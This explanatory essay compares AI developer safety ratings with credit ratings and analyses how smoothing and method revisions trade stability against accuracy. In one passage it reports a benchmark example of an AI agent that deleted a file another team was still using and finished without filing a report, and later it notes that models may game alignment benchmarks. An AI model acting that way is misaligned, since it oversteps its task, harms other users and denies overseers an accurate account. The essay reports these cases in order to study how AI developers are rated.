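# Stability versus accuracy when revising methods for rating AI developers' safety

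## What AI safety ratings are and how they resemble credit ratings

An AI safety rating is a published score or grade for an AI developer's safety practices or its models' behavior. Nonprofits, university researchers and at least one security company publish these ratings so that regulators, investors, customers and the public can compare developers whose internal work they cannot inspect. The practice is only a few years old, and AI raters now have to decide what to do with old scores when their methods change. Credit rating agencies have sold a similar product for more than a century, giving borrowers letter grades for how likely they are to repay. They have revised their methods many times, and their record of handling old scores is the longest available.

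A developer's score can change because the developer acted differently, because the rating method changed, or because the rater made or corrected an error, and readers usually see only one number. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly report card from a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risks, contains examples of all three. xAI, the maker of the Grok models, changed its conduct when it did not return the institute's survey for the summer 2026 edition, having returned it for the previous one. In the same edition, the institute changed its method by adding two indicators, or scored items, on serious safety incidents and military work. Such a change can move a company's grade even if the company did nothing new. The report also contains an error, since its scorecard gives OpenAI a C for a score of 2.28 while its text gives a C+. A C+ begins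 at 2.3 on the institute's scale, so the C is probably right, but anyone who had relied on the text would mistake a correction for a downgrade. xAI's overall grade fell from D to F between the two editions, and readers cannot tell from the letter alone how much of the fall was due to xAI.

A method revision is a change to a rating's indicators, weights, evidence rules or grade boundaries. People often confuse stability with continuity. Stability is how rarely scores change while the method stays the same, and continuity is how far scores stay the same, or at least comparable, when the rater revises the method. Either can conflict with accuracy, which is how well scores match the risk they are supposed to describe. For example, keeping an old test preserves a rater's time series, but the rater may then keep giving good marks for a test that no longer separates careful companies from careless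 ones.

### Who rates AI developers

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute graded nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the Chinese developers Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai, and Mistral of France. Its staff collect evidence on 37 indicators in six domains. One domain covers current harms, and another covers "existential safety", meaning a company's preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities. Most of the evidence is material that companies have published, along with news reports, benchmark results from other organizations and answers to a 35-question survey, which five of the nine companies returned. Seven outside experts then give letter grades, each in the domains they know. The institute sets no fixed weights within a domain, so one reviewer can base a governance grade mainly on corporate structure and another mainly on whistleblowing,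 and both grades go into the average. The overall grade is the average of the six domain scores. The 2026 grades ranged from 2.66 (C+) for Anthropic to 0.33 (F) for Mistral.

The overall grade averages six domains equally, so an indicator counts for more when its domain has fewer of them. Existential safety has four indicators, each typically worth about 4 percent of the overall grade, while information sharing has ten, each typically worth less than 2 percent. These weights are approximate because reviewers use discretion, and outsiders cannot calculate the actual ones because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. The institute acknowledges a tension between letting experts use their judgment and keeping them consistent. A larger weakness, which it also concedes, is that it cannot verify individual company claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

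SaferAI, a nonprofit that specializes in AI risk management, leaves much less to discretion. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies solely on their safety frameworks, the documents in which developers set out how they will identify and manage catastrophic risks from their models. They applied 65 criteria with fixed weights, grouped into four dimensions that count equally. Each criterion receives one of seven scores between 0 and 100 percent, and a firm commitment ("we will") earns more than a tentative one ("we may consider"). One researcher scored three of the dimensions, a second scored risk governance, and two more reviewed all the scores for consistency across companies. Totals ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that adopted the best existing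 provision for each criterion would still score only 51 percent. Low scores are unsurprising because the criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their practices.

Outsiders can check this rating because SaferAI published its quotations and reasoning for all 780 pairs of company and criterion. The scores don't measure whether a company keeps its commitments. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report them. Scores will be too low for careful companies that write little down and too high for careless companies with good drafters. SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, covered all of a company's public documents. The team later narrowed the scope to frameworks, partly because large companies publish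 much more than small ones.

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), measures disclosure, which is related to safety but not the same. A company could in principle earn points by revealing a good deal about weak safety work. Researchers at CRFM, with colleagues at MIT and Princeton, score developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose about subjects such as training data, model design and the model's effects after release. They ask each company for a report and compile one themselves if it declines. In 2025 they did this for six of the thirteen companies, using an AI agent to look for disclosures the team had overlooked. IBM scored highest that year, with 95 out of 100, but neither the Future of Life Institute nor SaferAI rates it. The team also changed its indicators for the first time in 2025 and made several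 of them stricter, and the mean score fell to 41.

Gray Swan, a security startup, tests the models themselves. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on December 1, 2026, has reports on 78 models and results from 17 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. The company's researchers write the benchmarks and keep the items private so that they stay out of training data. One benchmark measures how often AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks on their own, cheat to complete ordinary work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent assigned to free space in a shared build cache. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. The benchmark tests each model in 25 scenarios across 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant, and the score is the share of runs in which the agent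 cheated. Scores for 20 models ranged from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Scores of this kind can also change by chance. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, scored 4.1 percent, but Faisal notes that the confidence interval runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Repeating the test on the same model could plausibly give a noticeably different figure even if conduct and method stayed the same and nobody made a mistake. The scores also apply to individual models, and a single grade for Google would average out large differences between its models and across benchmarks. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent of runs, far less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's newest models were among the strongest on another benchmark, which measures resistance to malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads.

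Raters that assess such different things disagree about which developers are doing better. SaferAI gave Meta 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20, a gap too small to mean much. AI Lab Watch, a project by Zach Stein-Perlman, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5, and the Future of Life Institute gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a D+. Stelling and colleagues attribute the disagreement to scope: Meta's framework makes more explicit commitments on risk modeling and on monitoring after release, while the other raters also count research and model cards. The raters are also not fully independent. The institute takes its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and draws on SaferAI's evidence, although its own reviewers do the scoring. When the two agree about a framework, this is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between independent raters would be.

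### Ratings, audits and model evaluations

A rating places several developers or models on a common scale. An audit checks whether one organization complies with a fixed standard or its own promises, usually with access to confidential records. A model evaluation tests what a particular model can do or tends to do.

*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is an example of an evaluation. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within the UK government, tested whether three OpenAI models could find and exploit a route into a practice company network by themselves, when none had been deliberately planted. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result describes their abilities and does not rate how well OpenAI controls them. Gray Swan also runs evaluations, but it publishes the results for dozens of models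 side by side, so they work as a rating.

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that almost no company had obtained a genuinely independent review of its own safety evaluations. The arrangement described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, is closer to an audit than a rating is. Four outside organizations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) work in a secure environment on the company's premises and hold discussions with employees, under protocols for conflicts of interest and publication. They can learn things about OpenAI that a rater working from public documents could not, but their work does not produce a scale for comparing OpenAI with Google.

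Ratings are often based on evaluations, so any weakness in the evaluations carries over to the ratings. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reported for NPR that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators while questions remain about the state of the science and the field's independence.

### How credit ratings work

A company or government that sells a bond, called the issuer, is borrowing money that it promises to repay with interest by a set date. If it fails to pay as promised, it defaults. A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely the issuer is to pay. Three agencies, S&P, Moody's and Fitch, dominate the business. S&P and Fitch grade from AAA, the safest, down through AA, A, BBB, BB, B and several grades of C to D, for default. Moody's writes its grades differently (Aaa, Aa, A, Baa and so on). Plus and minus signs,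 or numbers at Moody's, divide most of the grades into finer steps called notches. A+ is two notches below AA, because AA- lies between them. Bonds rated BBB- or higher are "investment grade", and the rest are "speculative grade", informally called junk.

To rate an ordinary company, analysts study its accounts, meet its managers and make a recommendation to a committee, which votes on the rating. The agency then monitors the company and raises or lowers the rating as needed. In structured finance, the agency instead rates slices of a pool of loans. A bank or other sponsor gathers thousands of loans into the pool and sells claims on the payments in slices. Suppose a pool of mortgages is worth $100 million, and the sponsor divides it into a bottom slice of $5 million, a middle slice of $15 million and a top slice of $80 million. The bottom slice absorbs losses first, followed by the middle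 and then the top. If borrowers fail to repay $12 million, holders of the bottom slice lose everything, holders of the middle slice lose $7 million, and holders of the top slice lose nothing. The top slice can therefore earn AAA even when many of the loans are poor, provided the agency is right about how many will fail at the same time. Securities of this kind backed by home loans are called residential mortgage-backed securities (RMBS). A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) divides a pool of bonds or loans in the same way, and before 2008 the pool often contained middle slices of RMBS.

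The rating of such a slice depends heavily on a statistical model and its assumptions. If the agency changes one assumption, thousands of ratings may be wrong on the same day, though nothing has happened to any of the loans. In this respect, AI safety ratings resemble structured finance ratings more than the committee's view of a single company. When Stanford raises the standard for an indicator, the new standard applies to every developer at once.

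Credit ratings also trigger actions because laws and contracts refer to them. Under the international bank rules known as Basel II, a bank that lent $100 million to a company rated AA- needed at least $1.6 million of its own capital behind the loan. If the agency lowered the rating one notch to A+, the requirement rose to $4 million. Many investment funds may hold only investment-grade bonds, so a cut from BBB- to BB+ can force them to sell, and some loan contracts require a downgraded borrower to hand over more collateral at once. A downgrade can therefore worsen the borrower's financial trouble, which has long given agencies a reason to avoid rating changes they might soon have to reverse. After the 2008 crisis, Congress told US regulators to remove references to credit ratings from their rules, but ratings remain in private contracts and in the bank rules of many other countries.

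### Where the comparison breaks down

A credit agency can check its ratings against defaults. Dozens of rated companies default in a calm year and well over a hundred in a recession, so an agency can compare how often the companies it rated BB and BBB ten years ago have defaulted since. If the BBB group defaulted more often, something is wrong with the method. AI raters can't run this check for the outcomes that worry them most, because no AI system has caused a catastrophe of the kind that safety frameworks address. SaferAI's score of 34 percent for Anthropic is a share of an ideal list of commitments, not a probability.

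Better measurement might narrow the gap, but it is some way off. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, called the science of loss-of-control risk nascent at best. She wrote that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether a model that does well on alignment benchmarks has merely learned to game them. She worries that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" before there are clear claims to verify. These problems apply fully to grades for existential safety, but less to cheating rates, because Gray Swan counts something that actually happens in its tests. How far a cheating rate predicts a disaster is unknown.

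Credit agencies have sometimes lacked evidence too. Companies rated AAA almost never default, so the agencies have few cases against which to check their highest ratings. Before 2008, they rated mortgage securities using data mostly from a long period of rising house prices, and those ratings failed badly. They are the closest parallel in the credit record to AI safety ratings today. The parallel is weakest for ratings of ordinary companies, where agencies can test their methods against decades of defaults.

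AI safety ratings also differ from credit ratings in who pays for them. Issuers pay for most credit ratings, an arrangement that replaced payment by investors around 1970. Most AI safety ratings are unsolicited, meaning the rated company didn't request them, and anyone can read them free. This removes the most direct conflict of interest, but some raters still have ties to AI developers. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that then placed third of twelve in SaferAI's own ranking, as Stelling and colleagues disclose. According to Faisal, Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy, and also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

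An unsolicited rater also has less information. A credit agency under contract can ask for unpublished forecasts and accounts, and the issuer has a reason to provide them. AI developers can decline an unsolicited rater's requests. Of the companies that Stanford CRFM contacted for its 2025 edition, 30 percent agreed to submit a report, down from 74 percent the year before. A low rating from an unsolicited rater may therefore reflect nondisclosure as much as danger, and the rater often cannot tell which.

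Few laws yet attach consequences to an AI safety rating. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, and signatories of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must supply frameworks to the EU's AI Office. As Stelling and colleagues describe them, both sets of rules concern the framework and not anyone's score for it. The rules may discourage developers from making the firm promises that raters reward, since a firm promise earns more points from SaferAI than a vague one but also gives a regulator more to enforce. Laws to license private verifiers could change how much ratings matter. For now, a developer whose grade falls suffers embarrassment and perhaps some difficulty in hiring, but no forced sale of its shares. The argument that a rater must change grades slowly because each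 change does damage is therefore weaker for AI than for bonds.

The subjects of AI safety ratings also change faster than those of credit ratings. A bond's terms stay fixed for years, and a company's debts and earnings usually shift over quarters. Gray Swan's newest reports include four models released between November 12 and November 18, 2026. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3 for grades it published in July, and DeepSeek had released a new model after the institute chose which companies to include. SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's safety policy, which Anthropic replaced with version 3 in February 2026, after the assessment period closed.

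## Choosing how quickly a score should respond to news

In January 2002, after several large companies had defaulted, Moody's proposed changing its ratings faster. It considered shorter reviews, quicker reactions to important events and more rating changes without a formal review. It kept its slower system after more than 35 meetings with investors, issuers, regulators and others. Moody's report *Understanding Moody's Corporate Bond Ratings And Rating Process* (Fons, Cantor and Mahoney, 2002) says these groups strongly opposed changes that would make ratings more volatile.

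The users were mainly concerned about the cost of acting on a rating and then having to undo the action. *Analyzing the Tradeoff Between Ratings Accuracy and Stability* (Cantor and Mann, 2006), another Moody's paper, gives the example of portfolio rules that force a fund to sell a downgraded bond. If the agency restores the rating two months later, the fund has paid to sell and may pay again to buy back. Issuers' loan contracts may require them to provide cash after a downgrade, so a mistaken downgrade could even cause the default it predicted. Moody's therefore took particular care to avoid false alarms.

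Not all investors wanted slow ratings. *The effects of rating through the cycle on rating stability, rating timeliness* (Altman and Rijken, 2005) cites a 1998 survey in which 70 percent of investors thought ratings should reflect recent changes in default risk even if those changes were likely to reverse within a year. Around the time of the Moody's meetings, a survey by the Association for Financial Professionals also found investors dissatisfied with how slowly agencies acted. The answers probably depend on what people use ratings for. Managers bound by portfolio rules lose money when ratings change unnecessarily, whereas late changes are what hurt analysts looking for early warning financially.

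Agencies also had their own reason to avoid quick reversals, which look like mistakes even when the company's condition did change twice.

### How agencies kept ratings stable

Credit rating agencies aim for a through-the-cycle rating, which changes only with lasting shifts in risk. A point-in-time rating reflects the best current estimate of risk, including temporary changes. Suppose a carmaker's sales slump in a recession while its debts and market position stay sound. A point-in-time rating would fall and then recover, while a through-the-cycle rating would ideally stay the same.

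Nobody knows during a slump whether it is temporary, so a skeptic could suspect that rating agencies call bad news "temporary" to excuse infrequent reviews. Löffler's *Can rating agencies look through the cycle?* tested this with Moody's ratings and default probabilities estimated from stock prices, using data up to 2005. Löffler estimated each company's long-run trend in default risk with statistical methods that use later data, which the agency did not yet have. Ratings helped to identify that trend and to predict changes in the stock-based estimates up to three years ahead. Agencies therefore seem to have had some ability to tell lasting risk from temporary risk.

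Credit rating agencies also changed ratings cautiously, even when they judged that lasting risk had shifted. Agencies don't publish their rule for this, so Altman and Rijken inferred one from the behavior of S&P's ratings. In the rule that fit best, the agency does nothing until a company's lasting credit quality has moved about 1.8 notches from its rating, then makes only part of the adjustment, about 70 percent for a downgrade and 60 percent for an upgrade. A company that has deteriorated by three notches would lose about two at first and the rest later.

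When a rating changes in several steps, the later steps are partly predictable. Fons and colleagues found that, between 1984 and 2001, Moody's downgraded 20 percent of recently downgraded companies again within a year, compared with 13 percent of companies whose ratings had not changed. Within the year, 5.8 percent of the recently downgraded companies defaulted, compared with 1.1 percent of the unchanged group, partly because downgraded companies have lower ratings. But a company's recent rating history also helped predict default among companies with the same rating. At B2, 10.5 percent of recently downgraded companies defaulted, compared with 5.3 percent of those whose ratings had not changed.

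Moody's published some of the missing information separately. An outlook gives the likely direction of a rating over about the next 18 months, and the agency's Watchlist names issuers whose ratings are under formal review. Users who wanted early warning could use them, while portfolio rules continued to depend on the slower rating.

### Measuring accuracy and stability

Accuracy is usually measured by the accuracy ratio, which shows whether companies that defaulted had lower ratings than those that survived. An analyst orders all companies from worst rating to best, then plots the cumulative share of defaults against the cumulative share of companies. If ratings were random, the worst-rated 10 percent of companies would account for about 10 percent of defaults, and the plot would be a diagonal line. Good ratings make the curve rise steeply at the start. The accuracy ratio is the area between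 the curve and the diagonal, divided by the same area for a perfect ranking, so it is 0 percent for a random ranking and 100 percent for a perfect one.

An accuracy ratio of 73 percent means that a randomly chosen company that defaulted had a lower rating than a randomly chosen survivor about 86.5 percent of the time, counting each tie as half.

The accuracy ratio measures only ranking. If every company became twice as likely to default, the order would stay the same and so would the ratio. This is a serious limitation for AI safety, because a rater could rank nine developers perfectly while all nine became more dangerous, and a measure of this kind would not show it.

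Stability can be measured in several ways. The rate of rating changes is the share of issuers whose rating moves in a given period. Moody's changed the ratings of roughly 20 to 25 percent of its corporate issuers each year, according to Cantor and Mann. The rate of reversals is the share of issuers whose rating moves both up and down within twelve months. Reversals are closer to what users complained about, since somebody may have acted on a change that didn't last. Viegas de Carvalho, Laux and Pereira (2014), in *The stability and accuracy of credit ratings*, combine the number and size of changes in a single figure, which rises when many issuers move a little or a few move a lot.

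### What the studies found

Cantor and Mann compared Moody's ratings with ratings derived from stock prices and company debts, using data on 2,820 issuers and 299 defaults from 1999 to 2005. The stock-based ratings ranked companies more accurately a year ahead, with an accuracy ratio of 84.6 percent against slightly more than 80 percent for Moody's. They also changed 18 times as often. Only 13.7 percent of issuers kept the same stock-based rating over a year, compared with about 78 percent at Moody's.

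The researchers then slowed the stock-based ratings down to see how much accuracy they would lose by becoming more stable. They tried updating the published rating only when its gap from the latest estimate was large, only when a gap had lasted several months, or by a mixture of the two rules. Waiting for a large gap worked best at every level of stability. To become as stable as Moody's, the stock-based rating had to ignore any gap smaller than five notches, and at that point it was slightly less accurate than Moody's. Cantor and Mann also adjusted Moody's ratings for outlooks and the Watchlist, which made them substantially more accurate and modestly less stable. They concluded that investors did not need Moody's to change its system. Moody's had an interest in that conclusion, though the results also show that its rating left out useful information the agency already had.

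Altman and Rijken separated the sources of stability. In *How rating agencies achieve rating stability* (2004), they had found that the cautious policy mattered more than the focus on long-term risk. Their 2005 working paper, a version of which they published as *A Point-in-Time Perspective on Through-the-Cycle Ratings* (2006), measured what each one cost. They used S&P ratings of 1,629 issuers from 1981 to 2001 and built statistical models that predicted default from accounts, company size and age, and stock market value. One model predicted default within a year and took in temporary changes. Another imitated the agency's own long-term view, with and without the cautious policy. The differences between them gave these estimates:

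| Source of the difference from a point-in-time rating | Reduction in rating changes | Delay in downgrades (years) | Delay in upgrades (years) | Accuracy ratio, one year ahead | Accuracy ratio, six years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus on lasting risk | 1.5 times | 0.32 | 0.18 | −4 points | −0.5 points |
| Cautious policy on changes | 5 times | 0.42 | 0.58 | −4 points | −2 points |
| Agency's better information | none | −0.18 | 0.03 | +2 points | +3.5 points |
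| Total | 7.4 times | 0.56 | 0.79 | −6 points | +1 point |

Stability delayed downgrades by nearly seven months and upgrades by more than nine. It also erased the agency's information advantage for predictions up to three or four years ahead. Its one-point lead at six years is smaller than the margin of error. When Altman and Rijken combined the agency's ratings with a simple model's scores, the combination predicted defaults over three years better than either did alone, with an accuracy ratio of 75.9 percent against about 73 for each.

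Such averages can hide what happens when a delay ends. Kiff, Kisser and Schumacher (2013), in *Rating Through-the-Cycle*, found that through-the-cycle ratings were at first more stable than point-in-time ratings, but were prone to sudden large downgrades ("cliff effects") and predicted defaults less well. They attributed this to the smoothing and delaying of rating changes. Using a tougher stress test to set ratings went about halfway toward reducing the cliff effects, but agencies could still delay changes at their discretion.

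Kiff's *Sovereign credit ratings* says that smoothing rules hold back downgrades until they come out together. Between the start of 2007 and mid-2010, six governments with investment-grade ratings lost three or more notches within twelve months. In 2008 Moody's cut Iceland by seven, from Aaa to Baa1. Smoothing can turn a gradual decline into a sudden large downgrade, but these cases alone don't prove that it did, because some declines are sudden. Iceland's banks collapsed in October 2008, and even the fastest rater would have made a large cut.

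Two other studies did not find that stability made ratings less accurate. Kiff and Kisser's later paper, *Rating Through-the-Cycle* (2018, revised 2024), examined a large set of the through-the-cycle ratings that banks assign internally to their borrowers and found no evidence of a trade-off in any period or type of lending. Viegas de Carvalho and colleagues studied Moody's and S&P ratings of US nonfinancial companies from 1994 to 2011 and found no significant relation between how much ratings moved in a quarter and how accurate they were.

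### Why the findings differ

Some of the studies made different comparisons. Cantor and Mann changed the speed of one rating system while keeping its information the same, so they could see how much accuracy was lost when it responded more slowly. Viegas de Carvalho and colleagues compared one quarter with another. Ratings move most in recessions, when companies' fortunes are also changing most, and an agency may then have to change many ratings just to stay as accurate as before. A weak relation between stability and accuracy across quarters is therefore little evidence of how much accuracy a slower agency would have lost.

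The accuracy lost by responding slowly also depends on the time horizon. Altman and Rijken found a large loss at one year and a small one at six, because a temporary slump can push a company into default next year but usually has little bearing on whether it defaults six years from now.

Researchers also disagree on what counts as accurate. *Banks' credit loss forecasts*, a study from the Bank for International Settlements, compared 65 banks' risk estimates with their losses from 2009 to 2022. The estimates ranked the banks well by their losses but did not accurately forecast how losses would change over time. The study links this to the estimates being through-the-cycle, meaning that they average risk over the economic cycle. Whether these estimates seem accurate therefore depends on whether they are tested on ranking or timing.

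The most useful explanation for a rater is that a rating can be stable because it measures something that changes slowly or because the rater delays reporting changes, and these reduce accuracy by different amounts. In Altman and Rijken's estimates, measuring lasting risk reduced accuracy very little at six years, while delay still reduced it by two points. Kiff and Kisser define a through-the-cycle rating as a forecast of how a borrower would fare under moderate stress, which is a way of measuring lasting risk. In their earlier paper with Schumacher, they criticized smoothing and delay. Another possible reason for the difference is that banks delay less than agencies do, since no outside fund has to sell when a bank changes an internal grade.

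Cantor and Mann point out that an agency using poor analytical methods can adopt better ones and become more accurate without losing any stability. A rater has to trade stability against accuracy only when it is already making good use of its information.

### How far a smoothed score falls behind

The cost of delay is easy to calculate for a simple smoothing rule. Suppose a rater scores a developer's risk from 0 to 100, with higher numbers meaning more danger. In each edition it mixes the latest estimate with the score it published last time:

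S(t) = aR(t) + (1 − a)S(t − 1)

S(t) is the published score, R(t) is the current risk, and a is the weight on new evidence, between 0 and 1. With a = 1, the rater publishes the latest estimate unchanged. With a = 0.25, three-quarters of each new score comes from the previous one.

Now let risk rise by d points in every edition, and call the gap between risk and score G. Just before the rater updates, the gap has grown from G to G + d. The update closes a share a of it and leaves (1 − a)(G + d). The gap stops growing when the update leaves exactly the old gap, so G = (1 − a)(G + d). Solving for G gives:

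G = d(1 − a)/a

With a = 0.25 and d = 5, the gap approaches 5 × 0.75/0.25 = 15 points. If score and risk both start at 20, risk rises to 25 in the next edition and the score only to 21.25, a gap of 3.75 points. Over the following three editions the gap grows to 6.6, 8.7 and 10.3. Once it nears 15, the score matches the risk from three editions earlier, which is a lag of eighteen months for a rater that publishes twice a year. The score then rises by about five points in every edition, so it looks responsive even though it never catches up.

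Smoothing does much better when true risk stays fixed and only the estimates fluctuate around it, because errors in different editions partly cancel. If the errors are independent, smoothing multiplies their variance by a/(2 − a), which is one-seventh when a = 0.25. Estimates that are typically off by 10 points then produce a score that is typically off by less than 4.

Most raters face both problems at once. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error, once the lag has settled, for a rater whose individual estimates are off by 10 points.

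| Weight on new evidence (a) | Risk steady | Risk rising 1 point per edition | Risk rising 5 points per edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no smoothing) | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.6 | 6.5 | 6.6 | 7.3 |
| 0.25 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 15.5 |

Light smoothing helps in all three cases. Heavy smoothing is best when risk is nearly steady and worst when it rises quickly. In this example, smoothing with a = 0.25 is worse than no smoothing once risk rises by more than about 3 points per edition. A rater who smooths heavily because they wrongly assume that risk is steady makes much larger errors than one who smooths lightly.

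If true risk fluctuates around a fixed level, how quickly a score should respond depends on who is using it. A smoothed score gives the usual level more accurately but misses the current danger. An investor who plans to hold a bond for ten years may prefer to know the usual level, but someone deciding whether to use a model this week would want to know the current risk.

### Which pattern AI developers follow

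Credit raters had good reason to expect some bad news to reverse. Altman and Rijken put the length of temporary credit cycles at about four years, and agencies had seen many companies decline in a recession and recover. AI developers have no comparable history, and their safety raters have only a few editions to work from, too few to estimate any one company's trend with confidence.

The evidence suggests that a developer's safety doesn't stay at a fixed level. Successive models have generally become more capable, and the danger rises with each generation if safeguards don't improve at the same pace. But safety practices tend to change in steps. For example, version 3 of Anthropic's safety policy replaced version 2.2 on a particular date, so a score that mixed the two would describe a policy that never existed. Some lapses are temporary, such as a model card that arrives two months late,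 but they matter while they last because people may be using the model in the meantime.

The best argument for smoothing is that AI safety scores are very noisy. Suppose three of the Future of Life Institute's seven reviewers grade a domain, and one moves from C to B after reading the same evidence in a different mood. The domain score rises by a third of a point, enough to turn a C into a C+, although the overall grade rises by only about 0.06 because it averages six domains. An early report of a safety failure may also turn out to be wrong, and a rater who cut the grade at once would then have to restore it. Such reversals would give developers an easy reason to dismiss the next downgrade.

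Smoothing is an easy way to reduce this noise but rarely the best one. Giving the newest score a weight of 0.25 reduces random error about as much as having seven times as many reviewers would, if their errors are independent, but it adds a lag that extra reviewers would not. Neither remedy removes a bias that all the reviewers share. For a test like Gray Swan's measure of cheating, a rater can run more scenarios on the current model. Averaging the result with an older model's score would also reduce the fluctuation, but the score would then partly reflect a different product.

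Slow scores also weaken the reward for improvement. Suppose a developer makes changes that should lower its risk score by 20 points. With a = 0.25, the score falls by only 5 points in the first edition and by less than 12 in total by the third. The same delay protects a developer that drops its safeguards, because its risk score rises just as slowly. Delayed rating changes at least spared bond investors some forced sales, but AI safety grades don't yet trigger such sales.

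For most AI safety scores, it is better to publish the current estimate with its margin of error and to smooth lightly, if at all. A rater that receives an unconfirmed report can announce a review, as Moody's does with its Watchlist, and keep the score unchanged until it has checked the report. If the rater wants to avoid trivial changes, Cantor and Mann's results suggest that ignoring small movements works better than waiting to see whether large ones last. Those results come from stock-based credit ratings and may not apply to AI safety scores. Raters that repeat the same measurement can test this by checking which weight on new evidence would have best predicted their next results.

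### Speed under one method and changes between methods

All of this concerns stability under a fixed method and doesn't settle how much continuity a rater should preserve when it revises the method. Some of the costs that investors described apply in both cases, because a fund manager has to sell after a downgrade whatever the cause. The worry about reversals applies less, because a rater that drops a flawed test has no reason to expect next year's evidence to bring the old score back.

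If the rater carries old scores through a revision, smoothing can blur the difference between a change in method and a change in a developer's risk. Suppose the old method put a developer's risk at 20 and a better method puts it at 60. If the rater keeps the same formula and gives the new result a weight of a = 0.25, it publishes 30, leaving out 30 points of a correction it already knows about. After four editions, the old method's result still makes up 32 percent of the score's weight. The rater should restart the formula with the new method's estimate, or recalculate earlier scores under the new method where it has the evidence.

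Restarting the formula can make many scores jump on the same day, as happened to mortgage securities in the mass downgrades of 2007. A rater can explain such a jump as a change of method. If it instead spreads the correction over several editions, a developer will appear to become a little more dangerous every six months, even though only the rater's method changed.

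## Recognizing that a method misses a new risk

A rater can't revise its method to cover a new risk until someone notices that the method misses it. In early 2004, more than three years before the mass downgrades of mortgage securities, analysts at S&P noticed that their mortgage model understated the risk of some newer kinds of loan. S&P took about another year to adjust the model.

### How the mortgage models fell behind

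Frank Raiter, who ran S&P's residential mortgage ratings group until 2005, described the agency's process to a Senate subcommittee in *Written Statement of Frank L. Raiter* (2010). A bank sent S&P a file with at least 85 facts about each mortgage in a pool. The model estimated how likely each loan was to default, combined the results for the pool, and calculated how much loss the lower slices had to absorb before a higher slice could earn its rating. Analysts needed the model because some pools contained ten thousand loans.

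In 1996 S&P introduced a statistical model built from the records of about 250,000 loans. It used each borrower's credit score, whereas the earlier rules had relied on the bank's own grade for the loan. Raiter believes it was the best model at any agency. But S&P had no records of its own on how individual loans had performed, and relied on data from its customers.

A model like this is limited by its historical data, and between about 2002 and 2006 lenders made many more subprime loans, which go to borrowers with poor credit, and Alt-A loans, which often go to people with better credit but little proof of income. Many of the new loans had low initial payments that rose sharply after two or three years. Suppose two borrowers have the same credit score, but one has proved her income and paid 20 percent of the price herself, while the other has stated an income nobody checked and borrowed the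 down payment. If the historical data contain few borrowers of the second kind, the model has little basis for estimating how much riskier they are.

Rising house prices hid some of the danger, because a borrower who couldn't keep up the payments could sell the house or refinance. S&P had added an index of house prices to its model to capture declines. According to Raiter, S&P also used the index to adjust for increases, so a boom could make a pool look safer.

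S&P also checked the bank's file, which the model used as input, for consistency but not for accuracy. Raiter says the agency discouraged analysts from even using the term "due diligence" for fear of liability. It relied instead on the issuer's promise to buy back any loan with false data. That promise depended on the company's ability to pay, and the companies included Countrywide, Washington Mutual and Lehman Brothers. Raiter's group asked S&P's corporate analysts for credit scores on these companies, but the analysts had no staff to spare. In a November 2007 email about a plan to review lenders more closely, an S&P employee wrote that the agency "should have been doing this all along". The email is among the exhibits in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2010).

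The agencies also had to assume how likely defaults were to happen together, or how correlated they were. This matters most for CDOs. Suppose a CDO holds 100 mortgage slices, each with a 10 percent chance of failing, and its top slice loses money only if more than 30 of them fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of that is less than one in 100 million. Now suppose house prices have a one-in-20 chance of falling nationally, and each mortgage slice has an 86 percent chance of failing if they do and a 6 percent chance otherwise. The average chance of failure is still 10 percent (0.05 × 86 + 0.95 × 6), but the top slice now has about a one-in-20 chance of losing money.

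The agencies did assume some correlation, but far too little. Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) reports that S&P put the chance of a AAA-rated CDO defaulting within five years at 0.12 percent, and that about 28 percent defaulted. Some of that gap came from underestimating how often individual loans would fail. S&P staff knew their correlation assumptions needed work and were revising them by March 2005. In May 2006 an employee wrote about an apparent error in the new assumptions and said S&P had already decided to postpone the change.

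### What S&P knew and why it waited

In late 2002 or early 2003, S&P introduced a version of its mortgage model based on about 650,000 loans. By then, its analysts were collecting data on 2.8 million loans for the next version. Their preliminary analysis, finished in early 2004, suggested that the model in use was underestimating the risk of some subprime and Alt-A loans. S&P adjusted that model in March 2005, but as far as Raiter knows, it never adopted the version based on 2.8 million loans.

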